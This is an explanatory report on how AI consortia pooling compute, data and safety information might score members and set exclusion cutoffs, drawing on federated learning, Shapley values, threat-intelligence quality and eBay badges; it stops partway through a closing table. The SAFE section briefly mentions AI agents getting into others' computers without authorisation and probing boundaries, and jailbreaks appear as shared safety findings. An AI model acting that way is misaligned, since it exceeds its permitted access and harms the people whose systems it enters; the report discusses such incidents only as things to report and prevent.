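# Setting Reputation Cutoffs for Members of Shared Compute, Data and Safety Consortia

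## What these consortia share and why they might exclude a member

An AI consortium is a group of organisations that share resources for AI work under agreed rules and can deny a member access to them. These resources are usually computing time, data, or information about what can go wrong with AI systems and how to prevent it. A member can get more from the pool than it could build alone, but it can also take a lot and give little back. A consortium concerned about this might keep a running score of each member's contributions and exclude any member whose score falls below a set cutoff.

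Some members score low because they could contribute but choose not to, and others because they are small or have had a quiet year with nothing to report. Raising the cutoff excludes more of both. Nobody appears to have studied such a cutoff in a working AI consortium. The evidence comes mostly from simulated machine learning, file-sharing communities, online markets, laboratory games and alliances of security firms, all of which differ from AI consortia in ways that limit how far the findings apply.

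### What the members pool

The best-documented arrangement is for sharing safety information. The members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit launched in July 2023, are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 all the member firms signed a voluntary agreement to warn one another about three kinds of problem. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists these as flaws in models, such as jailbreaks (inputs that get a model past its safeguards); threats, meaning attempts to break into a model or manipulate it; and capabilities that could do large-scale harm, such as helping with biological weapons. The information goes only to member firms. By February 2026 they had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, according to the Forum's *Progress Update*. The Forum's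 *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* explains that recipients may use what they get only for listed safety and security purposes, such as testing a model or improving its defences.

A newer scheme would be much broader. In August 2026 the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 120 organisations including Nvidia, Cisco and CrowdStrike, published a draft proposal for a Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) compares it to NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation safety. Members would report, among other things, any case in which an AI system got into someone else's computers without authorisation or breached confidential information, as well as certain near misses. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), a confidential first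 report would be due within four business days, a public preliminary report within 30 days where appropriate, and an update on repairs within 90 days. The Open Secure AI Alliance's site, *AI security has to be built in the open*, still listed SAFE as a request for comments in September 2026.

The LUMI supercomputer in Finland is a simple example of a compute pool. A group of European countries paid for it jointly with EuroHPC, the European Union's supercomputing body. EuroHPC gets half the capacity, and the countries divide the other half according to what each put in. These members are states, and their contributions are easy to count because they are made in money. It would be harder to keep members honest if they were rival companies donating machine time.

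In a current example of data pooling for drug discovery, several pharmaceutical companies, including AbbVie and Johnson & Johnson, set out in 2025 to refine OpenFold3, a model that predicts the structures of proteins and the molecules that bind to them. The refinement uses structures that each company keeps secret and that never leave the company.

Federated learning makes that possible by training one model on several parties' data without any party sharing its data. A coordinator sends every member the current model. Each member trains it on its own examples and sends back only the update, which is the change in the model's internal numbers. The coordinator averages the updates, usually giving more weight to members with more examples, so that members with 100, 300 and 600 examples would count for 10, 30 and 60 per cent. It adds the average to the model and sends out the result, and the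 cycle repeats, often hundreds of times. The coordinator never sees the data and has to judge each member by its update alone. A member could therefore do no training, send back plausible-looking noise, and still receive the improved model. Such a member is hard to catch when members' data differ (papers call this "non-IID"), because a children's hospital and a cancer clinic will send very different updates even if both are honest.

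### Why a pool with a door is a club good

Economists classify goods by whether they are rival and whether they are excludable. A good is rival if one party's use leaves less for everyone else. An hour on a particular chip is rival, but a description of a jailbreak is non-rival because a sixth company can read it without taking anything from the other five. A good is excludable if someone can keep non-contributors from using it, which is possible with a locked data centre but not with a safety paper posted on the open web. A good that is excludable and at least roughly non-rival is called a club good. The usual textbook example is an uncrowded private swimming pool.

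The Forum's exchange and a jointly trained model both fit this description closely. A cluster with idle machines also fits, like the uncrowded swimming pool, but once a queue forms, each member's job delays someone else's and compute becomes rival.

A threat to exclude a member has force only if the consortium can withhold what it shares, and for information this is a matter of degree. Expulsion cuts off future information, but a company will still know about a jailbreak it learned of last year, and it will keep any copy it has of a shared model unless a contract requires deletion. Much also depends on what the consortium publishes. SAFE would turn incidents into public guidance and perhaps reusable tests. Cybersecurity Dive noted that OpenAI and Anthropic are not members of the alliance, but they could read that guidance like anyone else. An expelled member would therefore lose little more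 than the confidential part of the exchange. The Forum mostly limits sharing to its members for now, though it intends to try sharing with other frontier AI companies.

### The free-rider problem with four members

In a simple example, four members each have 10 units of effort. A unit a member keeps is worth 1 to that member. A unit it pools is worth 0.5 to every member, including itself, for a total of 2. Each member pools either all of its units or none.

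| Members who withhold | Each contributor ends with | Each withholder ends with | Total for all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | – | 80 |
| 1 | 15 | 25 | 70 |
| 2 | 10 | 20 | 60 |
| 3 | 5 | 15 | 50 |
| 4 | – | 10 | 40 |

A member gains 5 by withholding, whatever the other three do, because it keeps its 10 units and loses only the 5 it would have got back from pooling them. But if all four withhold, each ends with 10, half of what each would have had if all had contributed. If only two withhold, the two that contribute already get just 10 each, the same as with no consortium.

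Members have the same incentive to under-contribute whenever a pooled unit returns less than 1 to the member who gives it but more than 1 to the group. With n members and a return of m to each, this means m lies between 1/n and 1. If m is above 1, each member gains by contributing, so the consortium doesn't need to police contributions. Formal models of under-contribution add a good deal to this account, but the basic incentive stays the same.

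There is some reason to doubt that m is below 1 for safety information, since a firm that warns others about an attack may benefit directly when they close the hole. Julien Soriano, a deputy security chief at Nvidia, told Axios that SAFE had met "very little pushback" and that companies want to share. This is weak evidence, because he was speaking for one of the sponsors about a draft that binds nobody yet. Sharing also carries concrete risks. SAFE has no formal safe harbour, which would legally protect a company that discloses something damaging about itself. The Frontier Model Forum warns that information sharing quickly loses its value once participants fear penalties, liability or a competitive disadvantage.

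The temptation to withhold reports is stronger for near misses. In *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026), the security specialist Jacob Krell argues that near misses will be the most valuable reports, because an AI agent that probes a boundary and fails never makes the news. For the same reason, a member that keeps a near miss to itself is unlikely to be caught.

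Suppose the consortium denies the pool to anyone who contributes nothing. If the other three members contribute, a withholder ends with only its own 10 units instead of 25, while a contributor still gets 20, so contributing becomes the better choice. This improvement comes entirely from the threat of exclusion. Carrying out the threat does not directly benefit the members who stay. With one withholder, the three contributors have 15 units each, and they still have 15 after expelling it, because the good is non-rival and the withholder's use took nothing from them. Expulsion does directly benefit the remaining members of a crowded compute pool, where each member's share of 30 machine-hours rises from 7.5 to 10 when four members become three.

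A consortium that pools information therefore excludes members mainly as a deterrent, and perhaps to keep the remaining members willing to share. The Forum describes information sharing as reciprocal and heavily dependent on trust, and members may well stop sharing if they see another member take information without giving any. A compute consortium has the same reasons to exclude a member, and also wants its machines back.

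### Scores, cutoffs and two ways of being wrong

The only kind of low contributor in the example so far is the free-rider, a member that takes the benefit and could contribute its share but chooses not to. Real consortia also have legitimate low contributors, who give little because they have little to give or nothing to report. Suppose three members pool 10 units each, and a fourth owns only 2 units and pools both. Each member gets 16 from the pool. Without the small member, the other three would get 15 each, so they are better off keeping it. If the fourth member instead owned 10 units, pooled 2 and kept the other 8, the pool would receive the same 2 units, and anyone counting only units contributed would rate the two members equally.

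A reputation score is a running summary of a member's past contributions as the consortium measures them. One simple version keeps 80 per cent of last month's score and adds 20 per cent of this month's contribution. If a member has steadily contributed 10 a month and then stops, its score falls from 10 to 8, then 6.4, then 5.12. If the cutoff is 6, the member loses access in the third month, whether it stopped out of selfishness or because it had nothing worth reporting.

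The consortium can err by removing a member who is not a free-rider (false exclusion) or by keeping one who is (false retention). If members do not change their behaviour in response, raising the cutoff can only increase false exclusions and reduce false retentions, and lowering it does the opposite.

### What AI bodies publish about duties and removal

Today's AI bodies set conditions for members, but their public descriptions include no contribution score or cutoff. Security firms in the Cyber Threat Alliance already work under a similar requirement, a minimum sharing rule.

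The Forum's conditions mostly concern admission. In September 2024, the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* required a firm to show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, to publish guidelines for evaluating and mitigating their risks, and to support safety research. The firm also had to take part in the Forum's workshops and activities and fund its safety work for at least three years. The criteria contain no other number. The Forum has announced no quota of reports under the 2025 agreement and no procedure for removing a member that shares nothing, though the signed text may contain a private rule. The Forum also does not publish how much each firm has shared, so an outsider cannot tell whether the six contribute evenly or one supplies most of the material.

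The many numbers in SAFE's draft are deadlines. Besides the reporting timetable, Cybersecurity Dive mentions a 72-hour deadline for telling customers about a credible exposure of their data. An event triggers the duty to report, and under the draft, "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable." But a member whose AI agents never misbehave would owe no incident reports, and outsiders could not tell its silence from concealment. The Linux Foundation presents the scheme as a way to learn from incidents, without a focus on blame or enforcement, and neither its summary nor the press coverage mentions a penalty for missing a deadline. It is also unsettled who would impose one. The draft calls for independent governance, and Techzine reported that Nvidia was stepping back so that the alliance could have a neutral home at the Linux Foundation.

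The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, runs the US government's consortium and received more than 600 letters of interest. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs* (2023) opens participation to any interested organisation that can contribute expertise, products, data or models. Those it selects must normally sign a cooperative research agreement. NIST names the kinds of contribution it wants but gives no minimum amount, and the FAQs include no rule for removing members. As of the FAQs' June 2025 update, the consortium was closed to new letters of interest, so an eligible organisation could not necessarily join at that time. NIST promises that the consortium's work will be open and transparent, so a member that lost its place would mainly lose its part in the work and could still read much of the output.

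The newest body is still being planned. OpenAI said on 15 September 2026 that it was working on an industry standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the body would launch at the end of the year or in early 2027, without government oversight. It is modelled on FINRA, the organisation through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves, which can fine and expel its members. It is unclear whether the AI body could do either, because the planners have not set out its enforcement powers, according to Stan (2026) in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*.

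In *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李 of the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn relays a report that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also have not decided the scope of their planned AI safety body or how members will join. Meta and many developers of open models are not expected to be in the first round of evaluations. Some people in the industry fear that the body will become a barrier to entry and leave those developers with little say over the standards. If that happened, a company could be shut out before anyone had scored its contribution.

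## Free-riders, legitimate low contributors and what a score can tell apart

A contribution score doesn't show why a member contributed so little. Before choosing a cutoff, a consortium should work out what it would need to know to tell a free-rider from a legitimate low contributor, and how much of that information a score could provide.

### Three tests and five hard cases

A member is a free-rider only if it benefits from the pool, could give more, and chooses not to. A dormant member that gives nothing and takes nothing is not a free-rider, because it does not benefit. Most of the difficulty is in judging a member's capacity and choice, as five cases show.

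A small university owns eight processors and lends four of them to a compute pool whose corporate members own thousands. It benefits from the pool and could lend a fifth processor, but only by stopping some of its own research. The university is still a legitimate low contributor, so capacity can't sensibly mean everything a member owns.

A hospital might have only 50 scans of a rare disease and make all of them available for federated learning. Its contribution is hard to judge only because 50 scans seem negligible beside another hospital's 50,000.

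If a firm in a safety exchange reads everyone else's incident reports but files none, it may have had no incidents or it may be hiding them. It may also have nothing to report only because it doesn't monitor its AI agents. It seems right to count a firm that doesn't monitor as a free-rider, because monitoring is part of what it could contribute.

Another member benefits from the consortium and holds plenty of useful data, but the law bars it from sharing that data. It is a legitimate low contributor because the decision isn't its own. However, the law may block one kind of contribution and leave others open. A hospital that can't release scans might still donate computing time or pay for staff to check labels. If it declines to do those things too, the law no longer explains its low contribution. Legal risk is also different from a legal ban. Without a safe harbour, a SAFE member might understandably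 choose to follow its lawyers' advice and hold back a report, even though no law forbids sharing it.

The last case is a rich company that owns 1,000 processors and lends the consortium 20, the minimum asked of each member. It benefits, could give more and chooses not to. The three tests can't settle whether it is a free-rider without a standard of contribution, because a free-rider is a member that could contribute *its share* and doesn't, and the company's share depends on what the members agreed to. If they agreed on 20 each, the company has done what they asked, and calling it a free-rider would change the rule afterwards. If they meant each member to give in proportion to what it owns, the company is free-riding on a large scale.

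Some of the tests are also much easier for a consortium to apply than others. Its usage logs show who benefits, at least from shared compute. It can count a member's machines, but it mostly has to take the member's word about how much data they hold, and it has almost no way to count incidents that nobody reported. It never directly observes whether a member chose to contribute little.

### Four standards of contribution

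The simplest standard is volume, a count of processors, records or reports. With a minimum of 20 processors, the company passes and the university fails, even though it lends half of what it has. The hospital does just as badly on a count of scans. People probably use volume because it is easy to check and hard to dispute, but it measures a member's size more than its willingness to contribute.

Share of capacity divides what a member gives by what it could give. The university now scores 50 per cent, the hospital 100 per cent and the company 2 per cent. Of the four standards, this is the closest to the definition of a free-rider, and it sorts those three cases well. Its weakness is the denominator, because every member gains by understating its capacity, and a company that says its other 980 processors are busy may be telling the truth. For the firm with no incidents, the score is undefined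 (zero divided by zero). For the member that can't lawfully share its data, the score is zero if capacity means the data it holds, and undefined if capacity means the data it is free to release.

A consortium could instead compare what a member contributes with what it uses. Suppose the university uses the equivalent of 12 processors from the pool and the company uses 10. The university then contributes a third of what it uses, while the company contributes twice what it uses and looks generous. This standard is hardest on small members, who often join because they need more than they own. It also requires a measure of benefit, which barely exists for information, because the same warning about a jailbreak may save one reader from a disaster and be useless to another who already knew about it.

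Marginal contribution, the improvement in the pooled result from one member's input, is the only one of the four that can credit the hospital for the rarity of its data. Fifty scans of a disease that nobody else has may teach a model something that 50,000 ordinary scans can't. Some experimental support comes from Bai and Zhi (2026), who found in *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?* that image classifiers trained on selections that missed a whole class correctly classified only 0 to 5 per cent of that class's test images.

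The hospital's score still depends heavily on the test. Suppose the consortium tests its model on 10,000 scans, 50 of which show the rare disease, and the hospital's data take the model from recognising none of the 50 to recognising 40. Overall accuracy rises by 0.4 percentage points, which could easily be mistaken for ordinary variation between training runs. If the consortium measures accuracy on the rare disease separately, the same improvement is 80 percentage points.

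Scoring members by marginal contribution doesn't help the university, because its four processors add only four processors to the pool. In a data pool, it may also overrate a rich member that shares only the minimum, if that minimum happens to include something unique.

| Case | Volume | Share of capacity | Share of benefit received | Marginal contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small university | Low | High | Low if it uses the pool heavily | Low |
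| Hospital with 50 rare scans | Low | High | Probably low | High, if the test includes enough rare cases |
| Firm with no incidents | Zero | Undefined | Zero | Zero |
| Member barred by law | Zero | Zero or undefined | Zero | Zero |
| Rich member giving the minimum | Just passes | Low | High if it uses the pool lightly | Depends on what it gives |

None of the four helps a consortium judge the firm that has no incidents or the member that can't lawfully share, because all of them start from what a member gave and these two gave nothing. The consortium needs other evidence, such as proof that the firm monitors its systems, or the text of the law that the other member relies on.

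### Duplicate data and the Shapley value

Marginal contribution can be measured in several ways, which can rank the same members in opposite orders. Suppose three members train a model together. A and B hold the same 100 records, and C holds 10 records that nobody else has. On some scale of usefulness, the model scores 60 with A's records, B's records, or both. C adds 10 to any group it joins, so the model scores 70 with everyone's records.

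C ranks last by volume, with 10 records against 100 each from A and B. The most obvious measure of marginal contribution is the value the pool loses when a member leaves, called the leave-one-out value. If A leaves, B still supplies the same records and the pool is still worth 70, so A scores 0. B scores 0 for the same reason. If C leaves, the pool's value drops to 60, so C scores 10 and moves from last place to first.

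The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, removes those zeros. It is a member's average marginal contribution across every order in which the members could join, such as the six possible orders for three members.

| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 60 | 0 | 10 |
| A, C, B | 60 | 0 | 10 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 60 | 10 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 60 | 10 |
| C, A, B | 60 | 0 | 10 |
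| C, B, A | 0 | 60 | 10 |
| Average | 30 | 30 | 10 |

For n members, the formula for member i is

φᵢ = (1/n!) × Σ [v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P)]

Here v gives the worth of any group, P is the set of members who join before i, and the sum runs over all n! orders. The formula is appealing because it guarantees four properties. The scores add up to the worth of the whole pool (30 + 30 + 10 = 70). Two members who add the same amount to every group get the same score. A member who adds nothing to any group gets zero. A member's scores from two separate tasks add up to its score for both together. Zhang, Oettershagen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification* that no other formula has all four properties.

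If the consortium adds a cutoff, the choice of measure alone determines who is excluded, because the members' behavior is the same in every case. A minimum of 50 records excludes C, and the pool falls to 60. A minimum leave-one-out value of 5 excludes A and B, and the pool falls to 10 if the consortium removes both at once. If it instead removes A first and recalculates, B's score rises from 0 to 60 and B stays. A minimum Shapley value of 20 again excludes C.

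The Shapley value is a reasonable way to divide credit, but it can be a poor guide to which members to keep. If the consortium had room for only two members and kept the top two scorers, A and B, its pool would be worth 60, while A and C together would be worth 70. Bai and Zhi make this argument about individual training examples. In one of their tests, the 10 examples with the highest Shapley values covered only 6.0 of the 10 kinds of data, while a method that took account of the examples already chosen covered 9.7. The same arithmetic applies to member organisations whose contributions overlap.

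A member's Shapley value can also fall because of what others do. Bai and Zhi show that when several parties hold the same thing, each has a leave-one-out value of zero and a Shapley value equal to the thing's worth divided by the number of holders. If five more members joined with A's records, A's score would drop from 30 to about 8.6, below C's, though A had changed nothing. *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization* (2026) shows the same pattern in an eight-point dataset, where the one point with no similar neighbours had the highest Shapley value and was the only point whose removal made any difference. *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation* (2026) studies how one data owner's value changes as more owners join. If a consortium grows from six members to sixty, some of the original six may fall below a cutoff they had all passed.

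You can't tell from these numbers how A and B came to hold the same records. A's score is half what it would be without B, whether B spent a year collecting the records or downloaded a copy the night before.

The calculation also takes a lot of compute, because it needs the worth of every possible group of members, and each group may require its own training run. There are 7 groups for three members, 63 for six and more than a million for twenty. Larger consortia would have to estimate the scores from a sample of the orders in which members could join, which adds sampling error.

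### Padding and the quality of threat reports

A member that knows how the consortium scores it may be able to raise its score without helping anyone. If the score measures volume, the member can pad its contributions with low-quality items. Security companies face a similar problem when they exchange threat indicators, which are clues to an attack, such as the fingerprint of a malicious file or the address of a server that controls infected machines. Al-Ibrahim, Mohaisen and colleagues point out in *Beyond Free Riding* (2017) that automatic monitoring tools generate huge numbers of raw events, and that forwarding these takes less work than cleaning and interpreting them. A company scored on volume can therefore look generous by passing on its raw logs.

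They propose scoring the quality of indicators instead, using four measures. Correctness is the share of a member's labels that match a trusted reference. Relevance gives more weight to threats other members care about. Utility gives more weight to informative descriptions than to vague ones. Uniqueness is the share of a member's items that no other member has submitted. The member's overall quality score is a weighted sum of the four.

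Al-Ibrahim and colleagues tested all their measures except uniqueness on about 12,000 malware samples from 11 families. The contributors were antivirus vendors whose labels appeared on VirusTotal, a service that runs suspicious files through many vendors' scanners. To judge correctness, the researchers trained a classifier on samples that analysts had checked by hand, and gave a vendor credit when its label agreed with the classifier's. For relevance, they gave 5 points for malware aimed at particular targets, 3 for trojans, 1 for tools that flood websites with traffic, and none for anything else. For utility, they gave 5 points for a recognised family name, 2 for a generic label such as "trojan", and 1 for an uninformative label such as "suspicious".

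Volume was often a poor guide to quality. Several vendors with very high volume, including those numbered 11, 18 and 20 in the study, had overall quality scores close to zero. Others, such as vendors 14, 57 and 58, had high quality scores and volume ratings 15 to 75 per cent lower. A single measure of quality could also mislead. Vendors 51, 53 and 59 scored very well on utility but badly on correctness and relevance, presumably because they gave files specific-looking names that were wrong. In *QoI*, a shorter follow-up using the same families and weights, Park, Alasmary and colleagues also identify some vendors with high volume and low quality, and others with the reverse.

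This is good evidence that volume is a poor measure of usefulness, but much weaker evidence about free-riding. Al-Ibrahim and colleagues call the high-volume, low-quality vendors potential free-riders, but the causes they list for low scores include confusing similar malware families and using generic names. A vendor can do both in good faith. Its customers mainly need to know that a file is dangerous, and a generic name like "trojan" is enough for that. These vendors also faced no threat of exclusion, so the study can't show how much a cutoff would lead vendors to pad their contributions.

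The quality measures also have problems. The researchers chose the relevance weights, which lower the score of a vendor that specialises in traffic-flooding tools, however good its work is. An AI company that mostly finds voice-cloning scams could lose out in the same way in a consortium concerned mainly with biological weapons. Correctness depends on who holds the reference. The classifier can only pick from families it already knows, so a vendor that was first to identify a new one would probably lose marks for it. No single vendor could have supplied a complete reference. For one well-known family, Zeus, it took 6 vendors together to detect nearly all the samples and 18 to label nearly all of them correctly.

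Scoring contributions on uniqueness would penalise duplicates, but it has the same problem as leave-one-out values. A and B in the example above would both score zero. Two AI companies that independently reported the same jailbreak would also score zero, even though the second report confirms the first. Al-Ibrahim and colleagues left uniqueness out of their tests because they thought it trivial to assess.

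Members can also pad their Shapley value with junk data. The Shapley value gives nothing to a member whose data never change any result, but random data sometimes change results by luck, especially in small groups where one record can make the difference. Zhang and colleagues added randomly labelled points to a small two-dimensional dataset and found that the original points' total Shapley value fell by more than 25 per cent, with the difference going to the random points. They prefer the Banzhaf value, which averages a member's contribution over all possible groups with equal weight, whereas the Shapley value puts extra weight on very small and very large groups. Lucky results in small groups therefore affect the Banzhaf value less. In their example, the random points' Banzhaf value was zero and the original points kept theirs. Banzhaf scores don't add up to the worth of the pool, but a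 consortium can rescale them, and a cutoff needs only a ranking or a threshold anyway. The example used a toy dataset and a simple classifier, so it is unclear how much switching to the Banzhaf value would protect a consortium.

### Luck, and eBay's move to measuring effort

Some members will score badly through bad luck. Two companies might each spend a month attacking their own models to look for jailbreaks, and one might find five while the other finds none. If the consortium scores members by the number of jailbreaks they find, the second company will get the same score as one that never looked.

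eBay had a similar problem with its Top Rated Seller badge, which buyers saw beside a seller's items in search results. Until February 2016, a seller could keep the badge only if no more than 2 per cent of its sales had a defect. Most kinds of defect came from customers: negative or neutral feedback, a claim, or a low rating for shipping time or for the accuracy of the item's description. Cancellations by the seller were the exception. eBay came to see this as unfair, according to Sifat and Alam (2026), in *When a Trust Badge Changes What Sellers Do*, because a courier strike could cost a careful seller its badge.

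Hui, Jin and Liu (2022), in *Designing Quality Certificates*, illustrate the role of luck by simulating sellers who do everything right but still get some complaints. If 1 per cent of customers complain at random, a seller with 2,000 orders will almost certainly stay under the 2 per cent limit. A seller with 20 orders has an 18 per cent chance of getting at least one complaint, which is enough to break the limit. If 3 per cent complain, the small seller has a 54 per cent chance of keeping the badge, while the large one has less than a 1 per cent chance. A small record therefore makes the result more random, which hurts small sellers when the limit is lenient and helps them when it is strict. Small contributors to a consortium would be affected in the same way.

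eBay's 2016 redesign replaced most customer reports with records of what sellers did. A defect now meant a cancellation by the seller or a claim that the seller failed to resolve and eBay decided in the buyer's favour. This definition covered far fewer events, so eBay cut the limit from 2 to 0.5 per cent, aiming to keep the number of badge holders about the same. Under a separate shipping limit, no more than 5 per cent of orders could be late, judged by tracking data where available.

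Hui and colleagues examined eBay's data on 380,978 sellers in 336 product categories from October 2014 to August 2016. Before the change, sellers in categories with harsh customers were less likely to have the badge. Afterwards, the proportion of sellers with the badge was almost the same in harsh and lenient categories, except among the largest sellers. The new measures had removed a penalty that had little to do with how sellers behaved.

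Sellers also moved towards the limit. Those who had been missing it improved, and those who had been comfortably inside it let their performance slip. To isolate the effect, the researchers compared sellers who had been late on 5 to 6 per cent of orders, just outside the new limit, with sellers who had been late on 4 to 5 per cent. After eBay announced the rules, the sellers outside the limit cut their rate of late deliveries by about 0.6 percentage points relative to those inside it. On eBay, then, doing only the minimum when able to do more, as the rich member does, was a common and predictable response to a clear rule.

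In the first six months, sellers apparently didn't neglect what eBay had stopped counting. The share of items that buyers reported as missing or not as described showed no systematic change, and neither did the share of positive feedback. But in the categories with harsh customers, sales became more concentrated, and the standard index of concentration rose by about 8 per cent relative to other categories. The badge required at least 100 sales a year and applied to the seller as a whole, which favoured large sellers. In an interview with Sifat and Alam, the researchers suggest certifying individual listings instead. A consortium could likewise judge each dataset on its own quality and ignore the member's total.

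The results come from one American marketplace, and because eBay changed the rules for everyone at once, there was no unaffected group for comparison. The stakes were also lower than in a consortium, since the badge was associated with prices 1.5 to 1.8 per cent higher and a seller that lost it could keep selling.

Still, measuring effort seems to be the best available way to assess a firm with no incidents to report. Such a firm can't produce incidents on demand, but it can show that it monitors its AI agents, keeps logs and follows an agreed testing procedure. The same evidence would also expose a firm that has no incidents to report because it never looks for them. A consortium may find effort harder to verify than eBay did, because eBay's tracking data come from the carrier, while a consortium would often depend on the member's own account. Effort also matters to other members only if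 it leads to something they can use. *Designing Quality Certificates* (2025), the journal version of the study, found that buyers valued the redesigned badge more in markets where eBay's records of seller behaviour matched customers' reports more closely. A consortium that rewards hours of testing should check periodically that the testing finds flaws.

### Telling rare data from bad labels

Measuring effort doesn't solve the hospital's problem, because the coordinator in federated learning has to judge the 50 scans without seeing them. One common indirect measure is loss, or how far the shared model's predictions are from a member's own labels. The hospital's loss will be high because the model was trained on very few examples of the disease. A careless member that labelled healthy scans as diseased will also have a high loss, because the model correctly predicts that the scans are healthy.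 A cutoff based on loss could therefore remove both the hospital and the careless member.

*FedPCA* (Wu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tries to separate members with rare data from members with bad labels by using a second measurement, the dispersion score, which ignores the labels. A neural network turns each image into a list of numbers, and images that the network can tell apart end up far apart. The dispersion score measures how widely a member's images spread into separate clusters. Wide separation suggests that the model can handle those images, whatever their labels. With correct labels, common data normally have low loss and high dispersion, while rare data have high loss and low dispersion. A member whose loss is unexpectedly high for its dispersion probably has bad labels, since the model should have done well on its data.

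In each round, every member sends the coordinator its loss and its dispersion score. The coordinator sorts the members into three groups with a standard statistical clustering method and treats the data from the group with unexpectedly high loss as mislabelled. It either drops that data or keeps only the examples on which the model is very confident, replacing the members' labels with the model's own. When it averages the updates, it gives extra weight to members with low dispersion, so that rare data count for more.

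The researchers simulated this with 50 members for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and with 20 members each for a set of brain scans and a set of skin images. They scored each method by its accuracy on common or rare images, whichever was lower. In the results below, 20 per cent of members in the photograph simulations and 10 per cent in the medical ones had all their labels scrambled. FedPCA here is the version that drops suspect data.

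| Images | Plain averaging | Best competing method | FedPCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 64.0% | 76.5% | 79.8% |
| Brain scans | 74.4% | 77.5% | 80.2% |
| Skin images | 37.8% | 48.0% | 54.4% |

The best competing method on the brain scans had even been told how many members had mislabelled data. On the skin images, FedGA, a method that boosts members the model serves badly, reached 48.0 per cent accuracy. Combining it with FedCorr, a filter for bad labels, cut accuracy to 22.7 per cent, well below plain averaging. To trace the general problem, the researchers compared how much weight each method gave to each kind of member. On the brain scans, FedGA gave a lot of weight to both rare and mislabelled data, and adding the filter reduced the weight of both. In a real consortium, members with rare data would lose influence because of other members' bad labels.

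FedPCA improves on loss alone, but it is far from a reliable test for free-riding. The "rare" images were ordinary ones with random visual noise added, a crude imitation of a rare disease. Members calculate and report both measurements themselves, so a dishonest one could send plausible false numbers. None of the simulated members was a free-rider that skipped training, and every accuracy comparison included some members with mislabelled data. If nobody had bad labels, the method would still divide members into three groups, and the tests don't show whether an honest member would end up in the wrong one.

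Bad labels don't show whether a member chose to contribute poorly, either. A hospital may have scrambled its labels through negligence, or because it has two overworked radiologists and a new computer system. The FedPCA results suggest that a consortium may not need to know the cause before it acts. The version that keeps suspect members and corrects their labels did about as well as the version that drops their data: 80.0 against 79.8 per cent on the photographs, 80.4 against 80.2 on the brain scans, and 54.4 for both on the skin images. In these simulations, the coordinator could protect the model by screening the data, without expelling anyone.

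## Choosing a cutoff when the score can be wrong

Some honest members will score as badly as free-riders, and some free-riders will score well. Any cutoff will therefore penalize some honest members, miss some free-riders, or both, and the consortium has to choose which error it prefers. The choice depends on how much harm each error does, how common free-riders are, and how much more likely they are than honest members to score low.

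### Weighing the two errors

Let E be the cost of a false exclusion and R the cost of a false retention, each compared with making the right decision. Let p be the probability that a member is a free-rider, given its score. Excluding the member is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so it has an expected cost of (1 − p)E. Keeping the member has an expected cost of pR. Exclusion is the cheaper choice when

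pR > (1 − p)E, or equivalently p > E/(E + R).

If a false retention and a false exclusion are equally harmful, the consortium should exclude a member only when the probability that it is a free-rider is above 50 per cent. This threshold falls to 25 per cent if a false retention does three times as much harm as a false exclusion, and rises to 75 per cent if a false exclusion does three times as much harm as a false retention.

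### Base rates and likelihood ratios

It is easy to overestimate p. Suppose 10 of 100 members are free-riders, and that 40 per cent of free-riders but only 5 per cent of honest members miss a reporting deadline in a given month. On average, 4 free-riders and 4.5 honest members will miss it each month. A member that misses the deadline is therefore slightly more likely to be honest, even though a free-rider is eight times as likely to miss it.

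The 8 in this example is a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if the member is a free-rider than if it is honest. The base rate of 10 per cent gives starting odds of 10 to 90, or 1/9. Multiplying these by the likelihood ratio gives new odds of 8/9, which is a 47 per cent probability that the member is a free-rider. If half the members were free-riders, the starting odds would be 1 and the same missed deadline would give a probability of 89 per cent.

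Some evidence has such a high likelihood ratio that the base rate hardly matters. *PoCQ* (Abed, Mahmood and Chowdhury, 2026) describes a federated learning scheme in which members publish a digital fingerprint of their update before anyone reveals an update. A member whose fingerprint matches one already published by another member has almost certainly copied that member's update, because honest training would practically never produce an exact match. The scheme permanently removes members only for violations that the records prove, such as this one. A free-rider can avoid a match by altering the copy slightly, and the consortium then has to rely on statistical evidence again.

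### A worked example with two overlapping curves

Suppose a consortium has 100 members, of whom 10 are free-riders. Each group's scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), with a mean of 60 for honest members and 30 for free-riders. Both distributions have a standard deviation of 15, so about two-thirds of each group score within 15 points of their group's mean.

For a score s, the likelihood ratio is the height of the free-riders' curve divided by the height of the honest members' curve, which works out as

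e^((45 − s)/7.5).

At a score of 45, halfway between the means, the ratio is 1, so the probability that the member is a free-rider stays at the base rate of 10 per cent. The ratio grows by a factor of about 2.7 for every 7.5 points the score falls below 45. At 30, the average free-rider's score, the ratio is 7.4 and the probability is 45 per cent. A member with that score is still more likely to be honest, because honest members far outnumber free-riders.

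Exclusion becomes worthwhile when the odds, (1/9) × e^((45 − s)/7.5), exceed E/R. Solving for s gives the best cutoff:

s* = 45 − 7.5 × ln(9E/R).

| Cutoff | Best when | Honest members removed | Free-riders removed | Free-riders kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45.0 | False retention costs nine times as much | 14.3 | 8.4 | 1.6 |
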